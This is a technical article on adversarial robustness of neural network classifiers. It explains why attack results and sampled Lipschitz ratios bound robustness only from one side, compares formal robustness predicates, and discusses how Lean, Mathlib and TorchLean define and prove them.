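# Empirical and certified robustness: why a sampled Lipschitz ratio is not a guarantee

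## Classifiers, small perturbations and two kinds of evidence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scanned digits into the numerals 0 to 9. It is adversarially robust if its answer stays the same when someone slightly alters the input. Researchers assess robustness by testing or by proof. Testers run the classifier on many altered inputs, measure how fast its outputs change between them, or search for an alteration that changes the answer. The results of these tests are called empirical robustness. Certified robustness requires a proof that no alteration below a stated size can change the answer.

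The subject took its present form with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered correctly classified images so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell, and every neural network they studied misclassified the results. They named such images adversarial examples. Research on them continues, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

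### Scores, margins and distances

Most classifiers use a score function to map the input to one number per class, then output the class with the largest score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines the neural networks it covers in this way. If a network gives a photograph the scores 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "fox" and 0.3 for "dog", it outputs "cat". The margin is the winning score minus a rival's, so here it is 1.5 over "fox" and 3.8 over "dog". Altering the photograph changes all the scores, but the output remains "cat" as long as both margins stay positive.

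A wide margin at one input is weak evidence about nearby inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin at an input than one of these constrained networks and still lose it after a much smaller change to the input.

Two definitions of distance are common. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. The two norms can rank changes differently. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, while changing one pixel by 0.5 has size 0.5 in both.

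Given a norm, the ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. With two coordinates, it is a disc in the Euclidean norm and a square in the maximum norm. An adversarial point is a point in the ball that the classifier labels differently from x, and the classifier is ε-robust at x if the ball contains no such point. Many authors, including Li and colleagues, compare the classifier's output with the true label instead. The two conventions agree when the classifier labels x correctly.

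### Bounding the distance from both sides

Every input x lies at some distance from the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The classifier is ε-robust at x for each ε below that distance and for no ε above it. *MACER* (2020), a paper on training methods, calls this distance the robust radius.

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score w·x + b and answers according to its sign. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest point where the sign changes as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 7 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance is 1.4. In the maximum norm the distance is 1, because lowering both coordinates by 1 brings the score to zero and no smaller change does.

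Deep networks have no such formula, and researchers instead close in on the distance from above and below. An attack is a search procedure that looks for adversarial points. If it finds one at distance d, the nearest change of answer cannot be farther away than d. In the linear example, an attacker who lowers only the first coordinate has to go about 2.33 before the sign changes, which gives a valid upper bound on 1.4, though a loose one. A certificate works from the other side. It is a computed result from which ε-robustness at x follows by a theorem, and that ε is the certified radius. Since the answer is constant on the whole ball, the nearest change cannot lie inside it. Hence:

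certified radius ≤ true distance ≤ attack distance

Weng, Zhang and colleagues compared all three quantities in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), using MNIST networks small enough for a slow exact solver to find the true distance. The figures below are maximum-norm distances, averaged over 100 test images. For each image, the distance is to one randomly chosen other class, which can be farther away than the nearest other class, but the same ordering applies.

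| MNIST network | Best certified radius | True distance | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 units | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0243 | infeasible to compute | 0.1484 |

On the smallest network, the attack's upper bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation was within 4% of the true value, while the certificate's lower bound was less than half of it. Only the lower bound supports a claim of safety, so the attack's greater accuracy here does not make it the better instrument. On the largest network in the table, the two bounds differ by a factor of six, and nobody could compute the exact value between them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) objects to measuring robustness by attack because an attack yields an upper bound and a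 security guarantee needs a lower one.

A failed attack yields no bound, because either the ball contains no adversarial point or the search missed one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often the search misses one. For one MNIST network and an ε of 0.4 in the maximum norm, a strong gradient-based attack produced a wrong answer on 39.22% of the test images. Their exact method produced one on 48.98% and proved that the remaining images had no adversarial point. The attack therefore missed an existing adversarial point for nearly one image in ten.

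The asymmetry arises because robustness is a claim about every point in the ball, so a single point that the network classifies differently disproves it. Tjeng and colleagues express the existence of such a point as a system of constraints and pass it to an optimisation solver. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is an adversarial point, and if it proves that there is none, the network is robust at that input.

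Testing can't guarantee that a classifier is robust to every small perturbation of an input. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes testing as evaluating a system in several conditions and observing its behaviour. A test therefore covers finitely many inputs, while the ball of allowed perturbations contains infinitely many others, on which the classifier can behave very differently. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, chosen by optimisation, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Testing with random noise alone would have made the classifier seem much more robust than it was.

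Measuring slopes at sampled inputs leaves a similar gap. The Lipschitz constant of a function is, informally, its steepest slope, meaning the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, over all pairs of inputs. Suppose somebody has proved that the margin of "cat" over "fox" never changes by more than 3 per unit of distance. If the margin at some input is 1.5, it cannot reach zero at any distance below 0.5. If the same holds for every other class, 0.5 is a certified radius. But if 3 is only the largest slope measured between a thousand sampled pairs, the same calculation does not certify the radius, because the function may be steeper between inputs that were not sampled.

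### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and an ε, and tries to determine whether the classifier is ε-robust at that input. It is sound if it never declares a non-robust point robust. It is complete if it always produces either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

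The meaning of "false positive" varies between surveys. Li and colleagues count a certification as the positive outcome, so an unsound verifier produces false positives. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts an alarm as the positive outcome, so completeness prevents false positives.

Incomplete verifiers save computation by calculating a lower bound on the smallest margin over the ball. If the bound is positive, no other class scores higher than the predicted class anywhere in the ball, and the point is certified. If the bound is negative, the network may be non-robust or the bound may be too loose, and the result does not show which. Complete verifiers work with the exact set of outputs that the ball can produce. For the common networks built from piecewise-linear units, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Users therefore set a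 time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it also returns "unknown".

The scoring rules of the field's annual competition show how much its members value soundness. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". A wrong result loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct results earn. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. A claim that no violation exists is harder to check, because it covers every point of a ball and no single input can confirm it.

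### Robust, certifiable, correct

Robustness is a property of the model, while certification also depends on what someone can prove about it with the methods and time available. Brau and colleagues stress that neither implies the other. A network may resist every alteration of a given size even though no known method can prove it. By contrast, the formula above certifies every input of a linear classifier except those exactly on the boundary, but the certified radii are tiny for inputs close to it.

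*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The "teacher" learned from images altered by attacks. The "student" learned to imitate the teacher on such images, with an added penalty computed from a proved bound on its worst-case error. The test allowed alterations of up to 2/255 in the maximum norm, or two steps on the usual 255-step scale of pixel brightness. Under a strong set of attacks, the teacher still classified 72.41% of the test images correctly and the student 68.39%. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, certified 65.08% for the student. For the teacher, it verified none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the paper lists the teacher's certified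 figure as approximately zero.

The 65.08% is the student's verified robust accuracy, the share of test points that the network both classifies correctly and has a certificate for at the stated ε. By the three-part inequality, the certified share is a lower bound on the true robust share, and the share that survives attack is an upper bound. The student's true share therefore lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from almost zero to 72.41%. The teacher may well be the more robust network, but nobody has shown that it is. Making the student certifiable lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.67% to 79.21%.

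Ten images are weak evidence for the "approximately zero" result, and training against attacks does not by itself make a network impossible to verify. Tjeng and colleagues determined, for every MNIST test image, whether an attack could succeed against a network trained this way with two hidden layers of 200 units. This took under four seconds per image on average. Whether a network can be verified also depends on its size and the strength of the verifier.

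Comparing one model's accuracy under attack with another's certified accuracy is risky for the same reason, though the bounds occasionally allow a conclusion. In *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers of persistence diagrams, which summarize the shape of a point cloud. At a radius of 0.01, in a distance suited to such diagrams, one classifier's accuracy under attack was 27.4%, an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Another's certified accuracy was 78.8%, a lower bound. Since the second classifier's lower bound exceeds the first's upper bound, the second is more robust on that test set at that radius. If the two figures had been swapped, they would not have shown which classifier was more robust.

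A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the network calls a fox a cat, a certificate at that photograph guarantees only that the network will give the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, which no current method is close to having. Even an answer that is correct at the centre can be wrong elsewhere in the ball, because a small alteration sometimes changes what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, constructed such alterations against certified models. The certificates covered these alterations, so the models provably kept their answers, but human labellers judged that the images now belonged to a different class.

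## Robustness and Lipschitz continuity as formal statements

Proving a network robust requires an exact statement of the claim, including which inputs it covers. In the formulas below, f is the score function, F(x) is the classifier's answer at x, and x₀ is the centre of the ball. The symbol ∀ means "for all", ⇒ means "implies", and ‖·‖ is a norm, which may differ between inputs and outputs.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues derived four notions of robustness from the ways researchers train networks and wrote each as a logical formula (*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, 2021). The first three rows of the table follow their paper. The last two rows are the ordinary Lipschitz conditions of mathematical analysis, on a region S and on the whole input space.

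| Predicate | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robustness at x₀ | ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x₀) | Every input within ε of x₀ has the same class as x₀ |
| Standard robustness at x₀ | ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | Within ε of x₀, the scores move by at most δ |
| Centred Lipschitz robustness at x₀ | ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ | Within ε of x₀, the scores move by at most L times the distance from x₀ |
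| Local Lipschitz continuity on S | ∀x, y in S: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ | Between any two inputs in S, the scores differ by at most L times the distance |
| Global Lipschitz continuity | ∀x, y: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ | The same for any two inputs at all |

Casadio and colleagues call the third predicate simply Lipschitz robustness. Here, "centred" means that one member of every pair is x₀. Their version of the first predicate, which they call classification robustness, uses the label in the training data instead of F(x₀).

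Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, distinguishes two forms of the first predicate. In one, the user names a class j in advance, and every x in the ball must receive it. In the other, it is enough that there is some class j that every x in the ball receives. The order of the quantifiers matters in the second form, because "for every x in the ball there is a class j that x receives" is true of any classifier.

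The fourth notion that Casadio and colleagues discuss is a substitute for the first. Training by gradient descent needs a function with useful gradients, and picking the class with the largest score doesn't provide one. Some researchers therefore require the true class's probability to stay above a threshold η throughout the ball. If η is above 0.5, no other class can reach the same probability, so the predicted class is constant. If η is 0.4, the prediction can change, because the true class could have probability 0.42 and another class 0.5. The true class can also have the largest probability throughout the ball without meeting a threshold above 0.5, for example with 0.45 against 0.30 and 0.25.

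### Which statement implies which

The Lipschitz predicates form a chain of decreasing strength:

global Lipschitz ⇒ local Lipschitz on the ε-ball ⇒ centred Lipschitz robustness ⇒ standard robustness with δ = εL

The first two steps only discard pairs. If the inequality holds for all pairs of inputs, it holds for all pairs in the ball, and in particular for the pairs that include x₀. For the last step, take any x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. Then

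‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ ≤ Lε.

With L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the scores move by at most 0.3 anywhere in the ball.

None of these steps can be reversed. The function x² has Lipschitz constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, but it rises by 201 between 100 and 101, and no single L works on the whole real line.

Wurm gives a function that satisfies the centred predicate at 0 but not the local one. Let g(x) be x when x is rational and 0 when it is irrational. Then |g(x) − g(0)| is either |x| or 0, so the centred predicate holds at 0 with L = 1 for every ε. But any ball around 0 contains a rational number q other than 0, with irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Since g is 0 at those irrational numbers, its output changes by |q| over an arbitrarily short distance, which no L allows. So g is continuous at 0 but neither continuous nor Lipschitz on any ball around 0.

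No neural network computes g exactly, but a very small one can have the same defect in a milder form. A ReLU is the common unit that outputs t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. Take

h(x) = 90·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 90·ReLU(x − 0.91).

This function is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises linearly to 0.9 at x = 0.91 and stays there. For positive x it never exceeds x, so the centred predicate holds at 0 with ε = 1 and L = 1. The slope is 90 during the rise, so the local predicate on the same ε-interval around 0 holds only if L is at least 90.

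The centred predicate is strong enough for a claim about x₀ alone, since robustness only compares each point with the centre. But the same constant may not hold at another centre. At x = 0.905, h is 0.45, and moving 0.005 in either direction changes it by 0.45, whereas L = 1 would allow a change of at most 0.005. A local Lipschitz bound over all pairs can be used at any centre in the region, as long as the new ball also stays inside the region.

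Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, because it bounds how far the output moves without relating that to how far the input moves. Around 0, the function √|x| changes by at most 1 for inputs within distance 1, so it satisfies standard robustness with δ = 1. At x = 0.0001 its value is 0.01, a hundred times the distance from 0, and closer to 0 the ratio exceeds any L. Casadio and colleagues conclude that some models satisfy standard robustness but not the Lipschitz version for any L. This is too strong for a finite ReLU network, which consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the slope of the steepest piece gives an L that works. That L may still be too large to be useful. For example, a ReLU network can compute the smaller of 90|x| and 1, which changes by at most 1 within distance 1 of 0 but needs L = 90.

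Confusion about δ can make a check much weaker than it looks. Casadio and colleagues set ε = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 10, although the Lipschitz predicate implies δ = Lε = 1 for those values. This may partly explain why they could verify standard robustness for nearly every image on some networks and the Lipschitz version for none. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses δ = L/ε instead of Lε. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, that gives δ = 100, a hundred times the movement that the Lipschitz predicate would permit. For ε up to 1, a counterexample to this check is also a counterexample to the Lipschitz predicate, but passing the check shows much less than satisfying the predicate would.

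### Scores and classes

The first row of the table concerns the winning class and the others concern the scores. Neither kind of statement implies the other without more information. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurred digit that a network classifies as a 7 with a probability of 51%. If a small perturbation raises the probability to 91%, the class remains 7 although the output has moved by 40 percentage points. If another perturbation lowers it to 49%, the class changes to 9 after a move of only 2 points. Standard robustness with δ at 10 points rules out only the first change, while ε-robustness rules out only the second.

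Casadio and colleagues think that standard robustness gets both cases right, and they advise against the class-based predicates where possible. Their advice seems sound when a network's probabilities feed into a further calculation, where a jump from 51% to 91% is a fault. A user who sees only the answer notices a 7 turning into a 9 but not that jump. Class-based robustness is the claim that no small alteration to the input changes the answer, whatever its faults on uncertain inputs.

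Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers or adversarial points. But it also divides the Lipschitz constant L by 1,000, so the network now satisfies standard robustness with a δ a thousand times smaller. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore not evidence of robustness on its own. It is informative when compared with the margin, which rescaling shrinks by the same factor.

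The class-based predicate can also be incompatible with correct classification. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier is ε-robust at two inputs and assigns them different classes, the inputs lie more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie in both ε-balls and would need both classes. So when a data set contains a 7 and a 9 at a distance of 2ε or less, no classifier can be correct and ε-robust at both. Casadio and colleagues warn that specifications can be inconsistent in this way when the data include examples near the true boundary between classes.

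### Robustness at every input

A classifier that is ε-robust at every input gives every input the same answer. Any two inputs a and b can be connected by a straight line, divided into steps no longer than ε. The point at the end of each step lies in the ε-ball around the point at its start, so both points get the same answer, and therefore so do a and b. If a and b are 10 apart and ε is 0.3, this takes 34 steps. Any classifier with at least two different answers must therefore have inputs at which it is not robust, namely those close to its decision boundary.

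It follows that a non-constant classifier cannot be Lipschitz either. Let the distance between any two different classes be 1. If F had Lipschitz constant L, any two inputs less than 1/L apart would have classes less than 1 apart, and so would have the same class. F would then be robust everywhere and hence constant. Lipschitz statements about classifiers therefore concern the scores or the margins, before the classifier picks the class with the largest score.

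Suppose that centred Lipschitz robustness holds with the same ε and L at every input. Along the same walk from a to b, each step changes the scores by at most L times its length, so by the triangle inequality the total change is at most L‖a − b‖. Therefore f is globally Lipschitz with the same L, whatever the value of ε. Wurm notes this equivalence. His function g does not contradict it, because g satisfies the centred predicate at 0 but not at the other rational points. Standard robustness at every input gives a weaker result. The scores change by at most δ per step, so the total change over a long distance is bounded, but the bound over a very short distance is still δ.

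Wurm also describes how ties can avoid the impossibility for classes. Suppose two classes have exactly equal scores whenever x lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and either answer is acceptable there. The first class scores higher to the left of this zone, and the second scores higher to the right. Then in every ball of radius up to 1/2, at least one class leads or ties throughout. Wurm calls such functions very artificial, since the usual training methods do not produce broad zones of exactly equal scores.

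Leino and colleagues let the classifier decline to answer. They add an output ⊥, meaning "abstain", and call F globally ε-robust if

∀x, y: ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(y), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(y) = ⊥.

Two inputs within ε of each other either receive the same label, or the classifier abstains on at least one of them. This relation is not transitive, so a and b no longer have to get the same label. The walk from a to b can go from "cat" through a strip of abstentions to "fox".

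An ordinary classifier becomes globally ε-robust if it answers only where a sound certifier has proved it ε/2-robust, and abstains elsewhere. If x and y both receive answers and lie within ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. The underlying classifier therefore gives the midpoint the same answer as both x and y, so x and y agree. For example, if the underlying answer changes from A to B at 0 on a line, and ε = 1, the new classifier answers A below −0.5, answers B from 0.5 upward, and abstains in between. The proof still holds if the certifier often returns "unknown", but the classifier then abstains on more inputs. Leino and colleagues build the decision to abstain into the network, using proved Lipschitz bounds on its scores.

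A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition, so the definition is useful only alongside a measure of how often the classifier answers correctly. Satisfying it also doesn't prevent an attacker from pushing an input into the strip where the classifier abstains, which denies the user an answer.

### Definitions in proof assistants

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks definitions and proofs written in a formal language. Its large mathematics library, Mathlib, has four separate definitions for what people loosely call a Lipschitz function.

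The global predicate `LipschitzWith K f` is defined as `∀ x y, edist (f x) (f y) ≤ K * edist x y`, where `edist` is a distance that may be infinite. `LipschitzOnWith K f s` is the same inequality for all pairs in a set s. `LocallyLipschitz f` is defined as `∀ x, ∃ K, ∃ t ∈ 𝓝 x, LipschitzOnWith K f t`, so every point x has a constant K and a neighbourhood t on which f is Lipschitz with that constant. `LocallyLipschitzOn s f` requires this only at points of a set s, with neighbourhoods taken within s.

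`LocallyLipschitz` is much weaker than "local Lipschitz continuity" in the table. It only requires that some constant K and some neighborhood t exist for each point, and both can differ from point to point. The function x² satisfies it, although no single K works everywhere. Every ReLU network also satisfies it, robust or not, because each one is Lipschitz with some constant. A certificate needs a known K on a known ball, which Mathlib expresses as `LipschitzOnWith` with the ball as s.

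Mathlib's theorem `continuousAt_of_locally_lipschitz` uses "locally Lipschitz" in yet another sense. It assumes the centred predicate, which says that for every y within distance r of x, the outputs at y and x differ by at most K times the distance between y and x. It concludes only that f is continuous at x. This hypothesis does not imply continuity at any other point, since Wurm's function g satisfies it at 0 and is continuous nowhere else.

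Mathlib also proves that a function that is Lipschitz on a set with constant K is Lipschitz on each subset with the same K, and that a function that is Lipschitz with K is Lipschitz with any larger constant. Standard robustness follows from the global predicate by the theorem `edist_le_mul_of_le`, which states that if two inputs are at most r apart, their outputs are at most K·r apart. In Isabelle, another proof assistant, the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lipschitz* has the all-pairs predicate under the name `lipschitz_on`, with one lemma that covers both a smaller set and a larger constant. Mathlib also includes the fact that every function is Lipschitz on the empty set with every constant. If a user enters a region with its lower limit above its upper one, the region is therefore empty, and the resulting proof is valid but doesn't cover any inputs.

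In *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, Goujon (2026) proves a theorem that applies the regional predicate to the function being approximated and the global predicate to the network. If a function is Lipschitz with constant 1 on a closed and bounded set K, then for any tolerance there is a ReLU network that stays within that tolerance of the function on all of K and whose weight matrices never stretch a vector. The theorem assumes nothing about the function outside K, but the network has Lipschitz constant at most 1 on the entire input space. Goujon checked the proof in Lean with Mathlib. The theorem establishes that the network exists, but it does not limit the network's size or show that training would find it.

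*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for writing, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean, and defines its robustness terms in the file *NN.MLTheory.LearningTheory.Robustness.Spec*. The first row of the table is `isCertifiedRobust`, defined as "the prediction is constant on the ε-ball around x₀". The second is `isAdversariallyRobust`, which requires "every input within distance ε of x₀" to have an output within δ of the output at x₀. The file also defines a global predicate, `isLipschitzContinuous`, and a regional one, `isLocallyLipschitz`, described as "Local Lipschitz continuity within the ε-ball around x₀". That description fits both the centred predicate and the one for all pairs, but the function h above satisfies the first with L = 1 and the second only with L = 90. Anyone who cites such a definition in a proof should therefore check the formula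 behind the description.

The name `isCertifiedRobust` can also mislead, because the definition contains no certificate. It describes a property that the classifier may have even if nobody has proved it. Another predicate in the file, `isUniformlyRobust`, covers a finite list of inputs, but these are only the centres, and robustness must still hold throughout the full ball around each one.

The specification file also defines `sensitivity`, the output change divided by the input change for one given perturbation, which makes no claim about any other perturbation. George and colleagues keep the code that computes such ratios from samples in a separate file, TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.LearningTheory.Robustness.Runtime*, with a warning that the largest sampled ratio is not a certified global bound. Their guide, TorchLean's *Learning Theory*, explains that diagnostics are useful but "not silently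 upgraded into theorems". A developer states the predicate, computes whatever evidence is helpful, and must prove a theorem linking the two if the evidence is to support a formal claim. The guide applies the same rule to a search that found no adversarial example, which remains evidence from a run of the program unless somebody proves that it implies `isCertifiedRobust`.

The linking theorems in TorchLean's *Robustness verification proofs* include one showing that Lipschitz continuity implies standard robustness, and another showing that a large enough margin, together with a bound on how far the scores move, preserves the winning class. How useful these theorems are in a given case depends on the numbers supplied to them. In TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.Proofs.Verification.Robustness.MlpRobustness*, the theorem `adversarial_robustness_certificate` proves that for any two-layer ReLU network with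 non-zero weights and any positive radius, there is a positive constant such that the output moves by at most that constant times the radius. Because the constant may be enormous, this holds for the most fragile such network as well as the most robust, and the user needs the constant's value to certify a radius. A companion theorem on single linear layers identifies a constant, the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector.

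The rule also applies to programs that check certificates. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, when such a checker accepts a certificate, this directly establishes only that it accepted. A guarantee about the network also requires a theorem that the checker is sound, and the theorem's hypotheses must hold.

### What the user must supply

A formula such as ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x₀) has no definite meaning until the norm, ε, the domain of x and the arithmetic used to evaluate F are fixed. Casadio and colleagues list the norm and ε among an engineer's choices, along with a method of sampling perturbed inputs for training. The sampling method is not part of the formula, so the engineer can change it without changing the claim.

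The norm affects both L and the shape of the ball. For example, the function that adds up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a Lipschitz constant of 28, the square root of 784, in the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm the constant is 784, because raising every pixel by 0.1 counts as a change of 0.1 and raises the sum by 78.4. If L is reported without its norms, a reader who assumes the wrong ones can be off by a factor of 28 on images of this size, and by more on larger ones.

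The choice of norm also affects how hard the predicate is to check. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, Wurm shows that linear inequalities can describe any violation of the first three predicates if the distance is the maximum norm or the sum of the absolute changes. Any violation then has a short description that a computer can check quickly, though finding one may take a very long time. Linear inequalities cannot exactly describe the curved surface of a Euclidean ball, so Wurm's proof does not carry over to the Euclidean norm.

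Choosing ε requires deciding which changes to the input should make no difference and on what scale to measure them. Many image networks begin by dividing each pixel value by a fixed number. If that number is 0.25, a ball of radius 0.1 around the original image becomes a ball of radius 0.4 around the rescaled image. A verifier that starts after the rescaling, with ε still at 0.1, therefore covers a ball with only a quarter of the intended radius. Choosing L is harder. Casadio and colleagues consider Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of their four predicates but also the hardest to interpret. In most applications, they see no natural meaning for a requirement that the distance between two output distributions be at most twice the distance between two images.

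The domain is easy to overlook because the formulas usually range over all real vectors. The proof that global robustness forces a constant answer needed every point on the line from a to b to be in the domain. If the permitted inputs form two clusters more than ε apart, a classifier can give each cluster a different answer and still be ε-robust at every permitted input. In digital images, each pixel takes one of 256 values, so for an ε below 1/255 in the maximum norm, the ball around an image contains no other image, and every classifier is trivially ε-robust. At ε = 2/255, a ball can contain about 10⁵⁴⁸ images of MNIST size, which is too many to test one by one.

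TorchLean's *Why Verification Matters* states that a robustness claim must specify the network's structure, its trained parameters, the region of inputs, the label and the kind of number used. A proof about an exported copy of the network may not cover the program that runs, for instance if the copy lacks a preprocessing step.

The proofs above apply to exact real numbers, but computers round, so a Lipschitz constant that holds over the reals can fail in floating-point arithmetic. For example, the function (x + 1) − 1 equals x over the reals, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, a common 32-bit number format, the computer rounds x + 1 before subtracting 1. For x = 2⁻²⁴, the sum rounds down to 1 and the result is 0. The next larger float32 number exceeds x by only 2⁻⁴⁷, but the sum rounds up and the result is 2⁻²³. The output changes by 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) times as much as the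 input.

George and colleagues wrote TorchLean's definitions so that the same formula can apply to real numbers, rounded numbers or intervals. As a result, familiar laws of distance, such as the triangle inequality used in the walk from a to b, may fail for some of these and need separate proofs. A theorem about the exact network therefore covers the network as it runs only with a second theorem that bounds the difference between the exact and rounded scores.

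## Why the largest sampled ratio is only a lower bound

A Lipschitz predicate covers every pair of inputs in a region, but a program can evaluate only finitely many pairs. For each pair, it can divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The largest of these quotients is the sampled maximum ratio, written L̂ here.

L̂ cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant L. By the definition of L, every pair in the region satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. Each listed pair therefore has a ratio of at most L, and so does the largest of them:

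L̂ = maximum over the listed pairs ≤ supremum over all pairs = L

The supremum L is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, so the largest sampled ratio L̂ is at most L. Sampling more pairs can raise L̂ toward L or leave it unchanged.

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant can make a certificate false. If the margin has value 1 at x₀ and Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is 1/L. Replacing L with the largest sampled ratio L̂ gives a radius of 1/L̂, which is at least as large and may be much larger. The resulting ball can include an adversarial point without any sign of this in the calculation. An overestimate of L is safe because it shrinks the radius, and the model's answer stays the same throughout the smaller ball.

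### A margin with a narrow dip

Consider a classifier on the interval from −1 to 1 that answers A where the margin

m(x) = 1 + 0.2x − 2000·max(0, 0.001 − |x − 0.3|)

is positive, and B where it is negative. The margin rises gently from 0.8 to 1.2, except between 0.299 and 0.301, where it plunges to −0.94 and recovers. Three ReLU units produce the dip, because max(0, 0.001 − |x − 0.3|) equals

ReLU(x − 0.299) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(x − 0.301),

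and a direct linear connection supplies the rest.

Take x₀ = 0, where the margin is 1. Any two inputs outside the dip lie on the same straight line, even if the dip is between them, so their ratio is exactly 0.2. A tester whose samples all fall outside the dip therefore finds L̂ = 0.2 and calculates a radius of 5, which extends well beyond the interval. But the margin reaches zero at about 0.2995, and the classifier outputs B from there to about 0.3005.

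The slope is −1999.8 on the left side of the dip and 2000.2 on the right side. The ratio for any pair is the absolute value of the average slope between its two points, so no ratio exceeds 2000.2. The pair 0.3 and 0.301 reaches this value, so it is the Lipschitz constant, and it gives a sound radius of about 0.0005.

| Number used as the constant | Value | Radius | Same answer throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
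| Sampled maximum ratio, dip missed | 0.2 | 5 | No |
| Exact centre gain at 0 | 6.47 | 0.155 | Yes |
| Lipschitz constant | 2000.2 | 0.0005 | Yes |

The centre gain compares every input with x₀ only. Its exact value is the supremum of |m(x) − m(0)| / |x|, which this function attains at the bottom of the dip, where the ratio is 1.94 / 0.3, or about 6.47. This is the smallest constant for which the centred predicate holds on this interval, and that predicate is enough for a claim about x₀. If G is the exact centre gain, then m(x) ≥ m(0) − G|x| for every x in the interval, so m(x) is positive wherever |x| < m(0)/G. The steep slopes inside the dip affect this argument only through how far they lower the margin below m(0).

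The centre gain gives a safe radius about 300 times as large as the one from the Lipschitz constant. But the centre gain is also a supremum over infinitely many inputs, although the formula for m makes it easy to find here. A tester who estimates it from samples outside the dip again gets 0.2 and a radius of 5.

### TorchLean's sampling functions

TorchLean's runtime robustness utilities include both calculations. The first takes a function f and a finite list of input pairs, and returns the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ on the list, in the Euclidean norm. A pair of identical inputs contributes 0, which avoids division by zero. For an empty list, the calculation returns 0 because its running maximum starts at 0.

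These conventions are reasonable for a diagnostic but unsafe for a certificate. In floating-point arithmetic, a positive margin divided by 0 is infinity, so a test with no data would certify every input. This is one reason to heed the documentation's warning that the result is not a certified bound.

Another helper turns a list of samples into pairs by joining each sample to the next and the last to the first. For 1,000 samples, it produces 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs. The choice of pairs matters even when one of the samples is an adversarial point. For the samples −0.7, 0.3 and −0.9, the helper produces all three possible pairs, and the largest ratio is 1.8, between −0.7 and 0.3. This gives a ball around 0 with a radius of about 0.56. The ball contains the sample 0.3, where the classifier outputs B.

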